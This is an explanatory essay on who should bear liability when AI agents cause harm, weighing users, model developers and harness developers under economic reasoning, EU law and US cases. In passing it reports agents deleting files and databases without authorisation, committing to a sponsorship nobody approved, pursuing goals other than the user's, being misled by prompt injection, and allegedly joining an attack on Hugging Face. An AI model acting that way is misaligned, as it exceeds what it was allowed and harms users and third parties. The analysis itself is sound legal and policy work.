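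## Who should be responsible: the user, the model developer or the maker of the agent software?

Even with sensible approval rules, the bookkeeper's agent may pay the wrong supplier or delete a client's records. Whoever suffers the loss bears it unless a rule shifts it to someone else. Whether that is right depends on who deserves to pay and which rule would prevent the most harm at a reasonable cost. These considerations can favor holding different people responsible, and neither depends on what the law currently requires.

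### What each party controls

The user chooses the task, the connected accounts and the permissions. A bookkeeper who uses an agent may be the only one who knows that a folder holds ten years of tax records and has no backup. The user also benefits from the agent's work, so it seems fair for them to carry some of the risk. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) gives the example of a person who replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. It would be wrong to blame only the developer in that case.

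This argument is weaker when users don't understand what they are choosing. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball generally favours limits on developers' liability, but he asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all these risks. A prompt injection, for example, may cause a loss that the user had no way to foresee.

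The model developer chooses the model's training data, design and built-in safeguards. Herbosch argues that developers are usually best placed to prevent harm and can spread the cost over all their customers through prices. Models are also so opaque that few others could find or fix their faults. When a developer improves a model's judgment, the improvement reaches every harness that runs the model, including harnesses the developer doesn't know about. But the developer can't make another company's harness ask for confirmation before deleting a folder.

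The harness developer decides whether the agent starts in a sandbox, which actions need approval and whether a "stop" message works. Many users never change the defaults, so the harness developer often makes the user's choices too. But it relies on a model it didn't train, and it may be a volunteer with no money to pay anyone.

### The least-cost avoider

Economists who study accidents call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "least-cost avoider". If that party has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to prevent it.

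Suppose a million people use the same harness, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of losing $20,000 through an agent's mistake. The expected annual loss is $2 per user, or $2 million in total. The harness developer could add a default safeguard that halves these losses for $500,000 a year. Users could instead isolate their agents, which would take each of them $100 worth of time. These figures are invented.

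| Precaution | Who takes it | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default safeguard | Harness developer | $500,000 | $1 million | Yes |
| Isolation by everyone | All million users | $100 million | At most $2 million | No |
| Isolation by one user with $5 million at risk | That user | $100 | At most $500 | Yes, if it removes more than a fifth of the risk |

For typical users, the harness developer is the least-cost avoider, since it would be wasteful to expect each of them to spend $100 to avoid a $2 loss. But for the user with $5 million at risk, even if the default safeguard halves the expected loss to $250, spending another $100 on isolation is still worthwhile if it removes more than 40% of the remaining loss.

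The answer also depends on how many harnesses there are. If the million users were spread evenly over 20 harnesses, each harness developer would have to spend $500,000 to prevent $50,000 of losses, and none of the safeguards would be worth building. If all 20 harnesses ran the same model, and its developer could prevent the same losses across all 20 for $800,000 by making changes on its own servers, the model developer would be the least-cost avoider. This favours putting more responsibility on model developers when many small harnesses share a model, at least for problems that a model developer can fix.

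Sometimes the cheapest precaution belongs to somebody else entirely. In the PocketOS case, it was arguably the hosting company's delay on deletions.

Responsibility should be shared rather than placed entirely on a single least-cost avoider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that never has to pay for it will invest too little in preventing it. In the example, the harness developer should build the safeguard and the user with $5 million at risk should isolate the agent, so both need a reason to act.

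### Dividing responsibility when control is divided

A natural compromise is to divide responsibility by what each party controlled and knew. This seems fair, but somebody has to work out what happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies don't publish everything about how they manage risk. Srinivasan (2026) adds that people debating liability usually assume one chain from developer to user, while people now combine agents from several providers that pass work to one another.

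Thirty experts discussed this problem at a workshop in Valencia in March 2026. Their report in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) says that to oversee an agent effectively, people need to be able to intervene, understand the situation, have the authority to act and have a procedure to follow. The bookkeeper has the authority but may see only a closing message, long after the mistake. If a false note in the agent's memory led to a wrong payment, it would be unfair to blame only the bookkeeper for approving it and ignore whoever designed the memory.

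Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a way to sort such cases using the agent's log. A court would look at the harmful step and ask four questions:

- Did the user set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of logged steps connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the permissions the user had granted?
- Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an irreversible action or one that affects other people, without asking for confirmation?

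Yao applies this to a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but he had not approved it. Yao compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor and sets the goal but not the method. Responsibility would then fall mainly on the companies that let the agent make large commitments without a spending limit or a confirmation step. If he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to sign contracts, he would share the blame.

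When an agent abandons the user's goal and pursues another, Yao would free the user of responsibility and hold the developer strictly liable. Yao compares the agent to an employee who leaves work to run a personal errand, for which the employer is generally not responsible. However, an injured person can still sue the employee, while an agent has no money to pay damages, so the comparison gives a stronger reason to free the user than to hold the developer liable. Herbosch, in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), considers comparisons with employees misplaced and thinks agents have more in common with ordinary products.

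Yao's approach also depends on good logs. Yao would count missing or selective records against whoever controlled the logging, so that companies could not benefit from keeping poor ones. That works for an agent on a company's servers. But when the harness runs on the user's laptop, the user may control the logs, so the same rule could penalise the bookkeeper for a setting that the harness developer left off. It would be fairer to hold harness developers responsible for having logging on by default, and users only for switching it off. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a log detailed enough to settle a dispute may also contain clients' private information.

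People seem to share out blame without being asked to. In experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held the human user less responsible when the story also included a developer, but their judgments of the AI hardly changed. This may be reasonable when the developer was careless, but it also suggests that each party could look less responsible simply because more parties are involved.

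### Strict liability or fault?

A party under strict liability pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while a party under fault-based liability pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Either rule can lead a harness developer to build the $500,000 safeguard.

Under strict liability, the developer would pay $2 million a year in compensation if it left out the safeguard. If it built the safeguard, it would pay $1.5 million, with $500,000 going to the safeguard and $1 million to compensation for the remaining losses. Under a fault-based rule, a court would consider the developer careless for leaving out a precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents. The developer would build the safeguard to avoid paying compensation, and users would bear the remaining $1 million in losses.

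The average cost per user is $1.50 under both rules. Under strict liability, the developer could add all of it to the price. Under the fault-based rule, the price would rise by 50 cents and each user would face an expected loss of $1. A user who loses $20,000 gets it back only under strict liability, which therefore works like insurance included in the price.

Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply. Under a fault-based rule, a judge has to estimate what a safeguard would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, the developer makes this estimate, with better information. A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* raises another problem with fault-based rules. If a company tests its agent, finds a danger and releases the agent anyway, the test results become evidence against it. A fault-based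 rule can therefore reward companies for not testing. This would be especially harmful for tests of misconfigured agents, which developers have only begun to run. A court could reduce this problem by treating a failure to test as carelessness, but it would need a standard for how much testing is enough.

The main worry about strict liability is that it could make users careless. If the developer always pays, the user with $5 million at risk has no financial reason to spend $100 on isolation. A thousand such users would add about $250,000 a year to the developer's costs, which the other users would cover through higher prices. Herbosch proposes reducing what the developer owes in proportion to the user's carelessness, and expecting more care from users who have better information. A cap on compensation would have a similar effect, because users with unusually valuable data would bear the losses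 above the cap.

The worry is also smaller for losses that users suffer themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that people have reasons beyond money to avoid harm to themselves. Compensation would not bring back 15 years of family photographs, so most people would still want a backup. These reasons are weaker when somebody else suffers the loss, so the bookkeeper may need more financial pressure to protect clients' records than to protect personal files.

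Strict liability could also make developers too cautious. Commenters on the forum post expect companies to block useful work to protect themselves, and they expect many lawsuits from people who followed bad advice. Herbosch is concerned that developers and users may abandon a useful new product if they have to pay for all its harms but receive only some of its benefits. He suggests society should sometimes bear part of the risk. This argument is more convincing for research tools that benefit many people than for an agent that files invoices, which mostly benefits the person who pays for it.

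Several proposals limit strict liability or trade it for other duties. *Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems* would apply it only to highly capable agents, along with mandatory logs and financial reserves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers from lawsuits over users' misuse if they joined a private system of oversight. A proposal from interface, a think tank, would grade agents by autonomy, as with self-driving cars, where responsibility moves from the driver to the manufacturer as the driver loses control. The analogy fits an agent's decisions better than its access, because a passenger can't redesign the car, but a user can make an agent more dangerous at any level of autonomy by giving it a live database password.

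### Volunteers, downloadable models and ignored warnings

Strict liability works badly for a volunteer who gives a harness away. A company can cover its costs by adding $1.50 to its price, but a volunteer who charges nothing can't. If a million people used the harness in the example, the volunteer would owe $1 million a year even after building the safeguard. Most volunteers would stop publishing long before they owed that much, and users would be left with the products of large companies.

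A fault-based rule is more suitable here, and volunteers could still have some duties under it. If a sandbox already exists, switching it on by default may take little more than an evening, and writing a plain warning takes less time. It seems reasonable to expect both, but not a $500,000 safeguard. A company that sells the same harness or hosts it for customers earns money from it, so it could take on stricter duties.

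Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't monitor how they use it, update every copy or stop anyone from training the safeguards away. Under the forum post's proposal, whoever runs the model would therefore be responsible, including a private individual running a DeepSeek model at home. This places responsibility with the person who controls the model, but it would make a hobbyist responsible for flaws that only the developer could have found. It would be better to hold the developer responsible for what it could have done before release, such as testing how the model handles a password it happens to find, and to hold the person running the model responsible for its permissions and any later changes.

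Commenters on the post disagree about how its rule would affect open models. One predicts that companies would release more weights to pass the risk on to others. Another expects businesses to avoid open models and pay for Claude, so that Anthropic carries the risk. Both could be right, because developers could release more open models even as businesses avoid them. Either way, a rule that frees developers of all responsibility once they publish the weights would reward them for giving up control of their riskiest models.

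A user who ignores a clear warning has a much weaker claim to compensation. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer's responsibility sometimes ends when a user deliberately gets around sound safeguards. Yao takes a similar view of users who knowingly switch an agent to autonomous mode, if the warning was specific and proportionate to the risk. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover false accusations against a stranger.

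Much depends on whether the warning informed the user. The bookkeeper learns almost nothing from a sentence in the terms of service or from the hundredth identical prompt of the day. A more informative warning would be "this agent can permanently delete all 4,200 files in Accounts, and no backup exists." Developers often can't write such a message because they can't predict what an agent will do. Herbosch takes this as a reason to leave more of the responsibility with the developers of complex systems. Even a perfect warning affects only the user's own claim, not those of the clients, who never saw it.

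### Employees and their employers

Suppose the bookkeeper works for a firm and installed the agent without telling anyone. It still seems right for the employer to compensate a client whose records the agent deleted, even though the employer didn't choose the risk and may not have known about it. The client trusted the firm, and the firm profits from the work and can buy insurance more easily than one employee can. The firm can also prevent a lot of harm cheaply, even without knowing about the agent, by limiting what each login can do and keeping backups.

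How the employer and the employee should split the cost is a separate question. An employee who broke a clear rule when an approved, isolated agent was available deserves more blame than one whose firm demanded faster work and had no policy. Making employees pay large sums would probably backfire, because they would hide their agents and report mistakes late.

The firm's ignorance shouldn't make the harness developer fully responsible, because the developer knew even less about the client. The developer might be partly responsible if it had designed the harness to avoid a company's security controls.

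### People who agreed to nothing

The case for making somebody else pay is clearest when the injured person never chose to use the agent. The gym member who lost a place on a waitlist could not have set narrower permissions or read a warning. Herbosch argues that giving victims an incentive to be careful is pointless when they don't know an AI system is involved. He wants the developer and the user to have that incentive instead, and sees a strong initial case for holding both strictly liable.

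Contracts alone can't solve this problem. Ball would prefer developers and business users to divide the risk by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms. A florist might get generous protection from the developer and a hospital much less. In exchange, developers would be safe from lawsuits. The contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but one reader objects that the central question is what a careless developer owes an injured person with whom it has no contract. The objection seems right, because the two parties to a contract have little reason to be generous to a third. Lawmakers would have to set a minimum, and the outsider's protection would then come from the law.

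Outsiders also face the risk that people will blame the agent, which can't pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in written cases. In one case, a restaurant owner shared a server with the owner of a neighbouring electronics shop. The restaurant owner gave an agent the server password and asked it to fix a slow website. To free up space, the agent deleted old files without asking. Most of them belonged to the shop, which lost $100,000.

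Across four such cases, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system itself at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants moved part of its share to the victim or the user, not all of it to the company behind the system. Some of this was rescaling to make the remaining shares add up to 100%, but even after allowing for that, the victim or user received extra blame in 26 of 95 judgments.

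In the server case, participants assigned the shop owner an average of 41% of the blame. That may be fair, because in the story he managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups. But he had not chosen the agent or known it was there. Real juries might also decide differently, because they hear evidence and discuss it, while the participants read short stories alone online.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless companies and users. Under this rule, a victim can collect the full amount owed from any one of the parties at fault. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and is 10% to blame, the company is 20% to blame, and the user is 70% to blame but has no money. If each party paid only its own share, the victim would get $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the company would have to pay $90,000.

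This protects victims when users can't pay, but not when jurors shift the blame to the victim. It is also hard on a company whose mistake was small. Nguyen and colleagues accept that it could slow small developers, but think the stronger incentive for safety is worth it. A model developer facing such bills might refuse to serve harnesses it hasn't checked, which would reduce both the risk from untested configurations and the freedom to build new ones. Requiring users to carry insurance when their agents can affect other people, as many countries do for drivers, would compensate victims while putting less pressure on developers. Insurers could also charge less to users who isolate their agents, if they found a way to check.

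## What does the law say about who is responsible?

Lawmakers wrote most of the rules that apply to AI agents before many people used agents. The EU's AI Act, which regulators enforce, places duties on companies before anything goes wrong. An EU directive on defective products lets some injured people claim compensation. In the United States, courts mostly apply older law on carelessness, defective products and acting on another's behalf, along with a few new state laws.

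### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns different duties to model providers, system providers and deployers. A model developer such as OpenAI is a model provider. A harness developer is usually a system provider, because the harness gives the model an interface and a way to act. Anthropic is both when it supplies Claude Code. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The bookkeeper is therefore a deployer when the agent files clients' invoices, but not when it plans a family holiday.

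*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but not necessarily as "high-risk" ones. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or employment. The "intended purpose" is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. An agent that files invoices does not fall within these areas, but it would if its provider marketed it for ranking job applicants.

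General-purpose agents are hard to classify because they can be used for both high-risk and other purposes. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines that treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

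Providers of high-risk systems also have to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that this concept does not suit agents, because a developer cannot foresee the steps an agent will improvise. That seems too strong, because foreseeability in negligence law concerns the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI*. A developer can predict that an agent with permission to delete folders will sometimes delete the wrong one, even without knowing which.

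### When a user becomes a provider

Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its new provider and takes on a provider's duties. A company that adapts a general office agent to rank job applicants would probably become the provider in this way.

Giving an agent more access usually would not change its purpose. An invoicing agent with a password to a live database can do more damage, but its purpose is still to file invoices. Osmond and Jego give the example of a deployer who takes a downloadable model, adds a harness and connects it to a live database. They argue that the Act offers no clear way to assign responsibility for what this combination does.

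The original provider has to help the new one. Under an amendment adopted in 2026, this includes supplying technical documents, describing known failures and giving access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will presumably add such a statement, which would leave the new provider responsible for a system it knows less about than the original provider does.

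### Which duties apply now

The main duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI used in employment, education and credit assessment among the stand-alone systems.

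Model providers' duties have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, and regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding duties. Providers who follow the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also test the model with tools and a harness, use outside evaluators and keep monitoring after release.

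This comes close to requiring tests of realistic configurations, but only for very large-scale harm. A provider could comply fully without checking whether its model deletes family photographs when it runs in someone else's harness.

### Compensation for defective software in the EU

An injured person is more likely to rely on the revised Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the old directive still covers earlier ones. The explanatory recitals in the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), confirm that software is a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and that the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. A substantial update counts as a new product,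 so a harness from 2025 could come under the new rules with its next major update.

Under the directive, manufacturers are liable if the injured person proves a defect, damage and a causal link between them, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. This doesn't make a developer liable for every loss its agent causes, because an agent can cause a loss without being defective. The directive also covers only certain losses suffered by individuals. The table applies its rules to several examples, assuming in each case that the agent was defective.

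| What the agent did | Does the directive cover the loss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted family photographs that had no backup | Yes | It covers the destruction of private data |
| Deleted family photographs that the owner restored at no cost | Probably not | The owner suffered no material loss |
| Deleted a bookkeeper's client accounts | No | It excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses them privately |
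| Deleted a company's live database | No | Companies cannot claim |
| Sent a passport scan to a stranger | Not by itself | Data protection law deals with leaks |
| Paid the wrong person from a private account | Probably not | It excludes purely financial loss |

PocketOS would therefore have no claim under the new rules, even if a court found Cursor's harness defective. The owner of the lost photographs could recover the cost of restoring them, but compensation for their sentimental value would depend on national law.

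A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A court might apply the same reasoning to approval prompts and find that a harness developer should have expected people to stop reading them after the first fifty. A manufacturer also cannot make a defective product safe by adding a warning. However, a product is not defective just because a better one exists, so a claimant could not win simply by showing that Claude Code has safer defaults than another harness.

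The directive makes technical claims easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, the manufacturer has to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can usually also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence depends on what was knowable, so not testing doesn't help a developer qualify for it. Published research on misconfigured agents will make the defence harder to use.

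If an attacker exploits a defect in an agent, for example by planting an instruction, the victim can still claim full compensation from the manufacturer, though the victim's own carelessness can reduce the amount. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar rule for careless companies and users.

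The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Uploading code to a public site doesn't count as commercial, but charging for the software or supplying it in exchange for most uses of personal data does. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. The companies that sell products based on OpenClaw could therefore have to pay for flaws in OpenClaw's own code, while the volunteers who wrote it would not.

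### Negligence, product liability and agency law in the United States

American courts are unlikely to treat an agent as a legal person that can owe money. The law firm FKKS expects them to apply the law that governs human representatives and ask whether a person or company authorised what the agent did. Authority can come from an explicit instruction, from settings, or from a habit of letting the agent do something. A user's allow-rule could therefore be evidence that the user authorised an action.

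An agent's technical permissions should not settle what it was authorised to do, because users often permit more than they want. PocketOS's token could delete storage, but nobody had authorised a deletion. An outsider may still be able to hold the user to a deal if the user's conduct made it reasonable to believe the agent had authority. The man whose agent bought a sponsorship in Davos could face this argument, and he could also become bound by knowingly accepting the sponsorship's benefits. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that a United Nations model law takes a similar approach. It makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for a transaction unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way.

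Negligence depends on whether each party took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. A user could be negligent for leaving an administrator's password where an agent can find it, and a harness developer for letting the agent use it without approval. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* suggests that foreseeability will become easier to argue if incidents become more common. FKKS expects that running an agent with little oversight, which may seem like reasonable care today, could count as negligent once better practices become standard.

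In a product liability case, a claimant could argue that the agent's design was defective or its warnings inadequate. To judge the design, courts would probably ask whether a safer one was feasible. If a harness includes a sandbox but leaves it off by default, the claimant could point to leaving it on as an obvious safer design. However, courts developed this law for physical goods, and how far it covers software agents is unsettled. Many courts also refuse to compensate purely financial losses under product liability law.

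Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Florida is testing this by suing OpenAI for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, though the case concerns ChatGPT rather than agents (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that a claimant may not need to explain how a model works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. A court might treat an agent that deletes the wrong database similarly, though the user may have helped cause the mistake by giving the agent access.

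Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that somebody else shares the blame, so AB 316 does not determine how a user and a developer should split the cost. The state's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not give injured users a new claim for compensation.

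Software companies can also share the liability of the businesses they serve. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used the software.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The most important ruling so far on user-directed agents concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in agent, the Assistant, could log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of users' Amazon accounts, but an appeals court lifted the order on 4 August.

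Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, whose servers sent back instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's computer communicated with Amazon. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026) and concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

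This reasoning could also protect OpenClaw's developers, since an owner who runs the software on a laptop accesses websites from that laptop. It might not protect a company whose agents browse from the company's own servers. OpenAI's dots have their own cloud computers, so a court could decide that OpenAI itself had accessed the site.

The ruling covers only who would probably win under two anti-hacking laws. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including under tort law, which covers negligence. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. Eric Goldman, who comments on the case alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users instead. A user whose agent breaks into a site without being told to may have a defence, because the federal anti-hacking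 law requires intent. According to Independent Tribune, several law firms say no court has decided how to determine intent when an AI program causes the intrusion.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days in July. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, penalties of $2,500 per violation, and the return of any profits from the alleged violations.

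The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is mainly about OpenAI's own testing. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed protections from the experimental models, and it distinguishes them from released models with safeguards. OpenAI trained the models, built the test environment and ran the agents, so the court won't have to divide responsibility between a developer and an independent user.

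The case could still influence later disputes about users' agents. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the court agrees, claimants could make a similar argument against a company that gives an agent wide access after reading about earlier incidents. The argument would be weaker against a home user, who knows far less about a model than OpenAI does.

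### What contracts and licences can settle

OpenClaw's developers use the MIT licence, a short standard text that provides software "as is" and disclaims liability for any damages. OpenAI and Anthropic disclaim less but still leave most losses with the user. In 2025 their consumer terms for American users limited each company's total liability to $100 or the user's recent payments, counted over 12 months for OpenAI and six for Anthropic, whichever was greater. Under these terms, someone who paid $20 a month and lost $20,000 could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. People who buy API access to run another company's harness agree to separate business terms.

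These documents bind only the people who accept them. If the bookkeeper's agent deletes a client's records, the client, who hasn't agreed to any terms, can still sue. FKKS notes that contracts between businesses do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may examine disclaimers closely when a company designed or controlled the agent. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

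Companies can use contracts to divide costs between themselves. A business can require its supplier to cover losses from an agent's unauthorised actions, and the supplier can make human oversight a condition. Someone who downloads a free harness has no such agreement to rely on.

### A private person running OpenClaw at home

Suppose a person in the EU runs OpenClaw on a family laptop with a model from a large developer and the sandbox turned off. The agent is asked to free up space, and it deletes the owner's photographs and also a friend's, which were in a shared folder. Neither person has a backup.

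The owner has no duties as a deployer under the AI Act because the use is personal. The Product Liability Directive probably does not cover OpenClaw's developers if they supply the software non-commercially. That leaves the model developer, a commercial manufacturer whose cloud software counts as a product.

To succeed, the owner or the friend would have to show that the model itself was defective or, if full proof was too difficult, that it was likely to be defective. The developer could reply that the model met reasonable expectations and that the danger came from OpenClaw's permissive defaults. No court has decided how safe a general-purpose model has to be in a harness that its developer never approved. I expect such a claim would be difficult to win unless the model made a mistake that it would also have made in a well-designed harness.

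The friend is in a stronger position than the owner. A court could reduce the owner's compensation for running the agent without a sandbox, but it could not reduce the friend's compensation for the owner's carelessness. The friend could also sue the owner under national negligence law.

In the United States, the friend would probably start with a negligence claim against the owner. In California, the owner could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence. The owner could argue that an ordinary person would not have expected the agent to touch the shared folder, but that argument would be weaker if OpenClaw had displayed a clear warning. OpenClaw's volunteers could use the licence as a defence against a claim by the owner, but not against one by the friend. It is unsettled whether volunteers who give away an agent owe strangers a duty to choose safer defaults.

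### An employee who connects an agent to customer data

Suppose an employee of an online shop connects an agent to the customer database without asking anyone. The agent answers complaints quickly, but it sends one customer's address and order history to another customer.

In the EU, data protection law matters most here. The shop has to keep customers' data secure whichever tool its staff use, and it may have to notify the regulator and compensate the customer. The Product Liability Directive does not cover the leak and gives the shop no claim of its own. The AI Act adds little, because answering complaints is not a high-risk use. It is also unclear whether the shop counts as a deployer, since the Act refers to use under an organisation's authority and the shop never approved the agent. If the employee instead adapted the agent to rank job applicants, the shop could become the provider of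 a high-risk system, although most of the resulting duties would not apply until December 2027.

American employers are generally liable for careless acts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer didn't approve them. The shop could argue that installing a forbidden agent was outside the employee's job, but the employee was using it to do the shop's work. Blaming the software is unlikely to help either. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its wrong answers about fares.

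Blycha and colleagues go further, arguing that company directors ought to know about the risk of unapproved agents because their use is already widespread. They rely on Australian and American cases and a British statute about directors' duties, none of which deals with AI agents. They are also promoting their own system for registering agents. Still, a company that has never checked whether its staff use agents will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care.

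In regulated industries such as banking, firms have further obligations. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm primarily responsible but also regulate its AI suppliers, because no single party understands the whole system. Under current law, whether the shop can recover its costs from the harness or model developer depends largely on the contract. If the employee accepted the contract terms without permission, the shop might argue that the terms do not bind it, but would then have trouble relying on any promises the supplier made in them.
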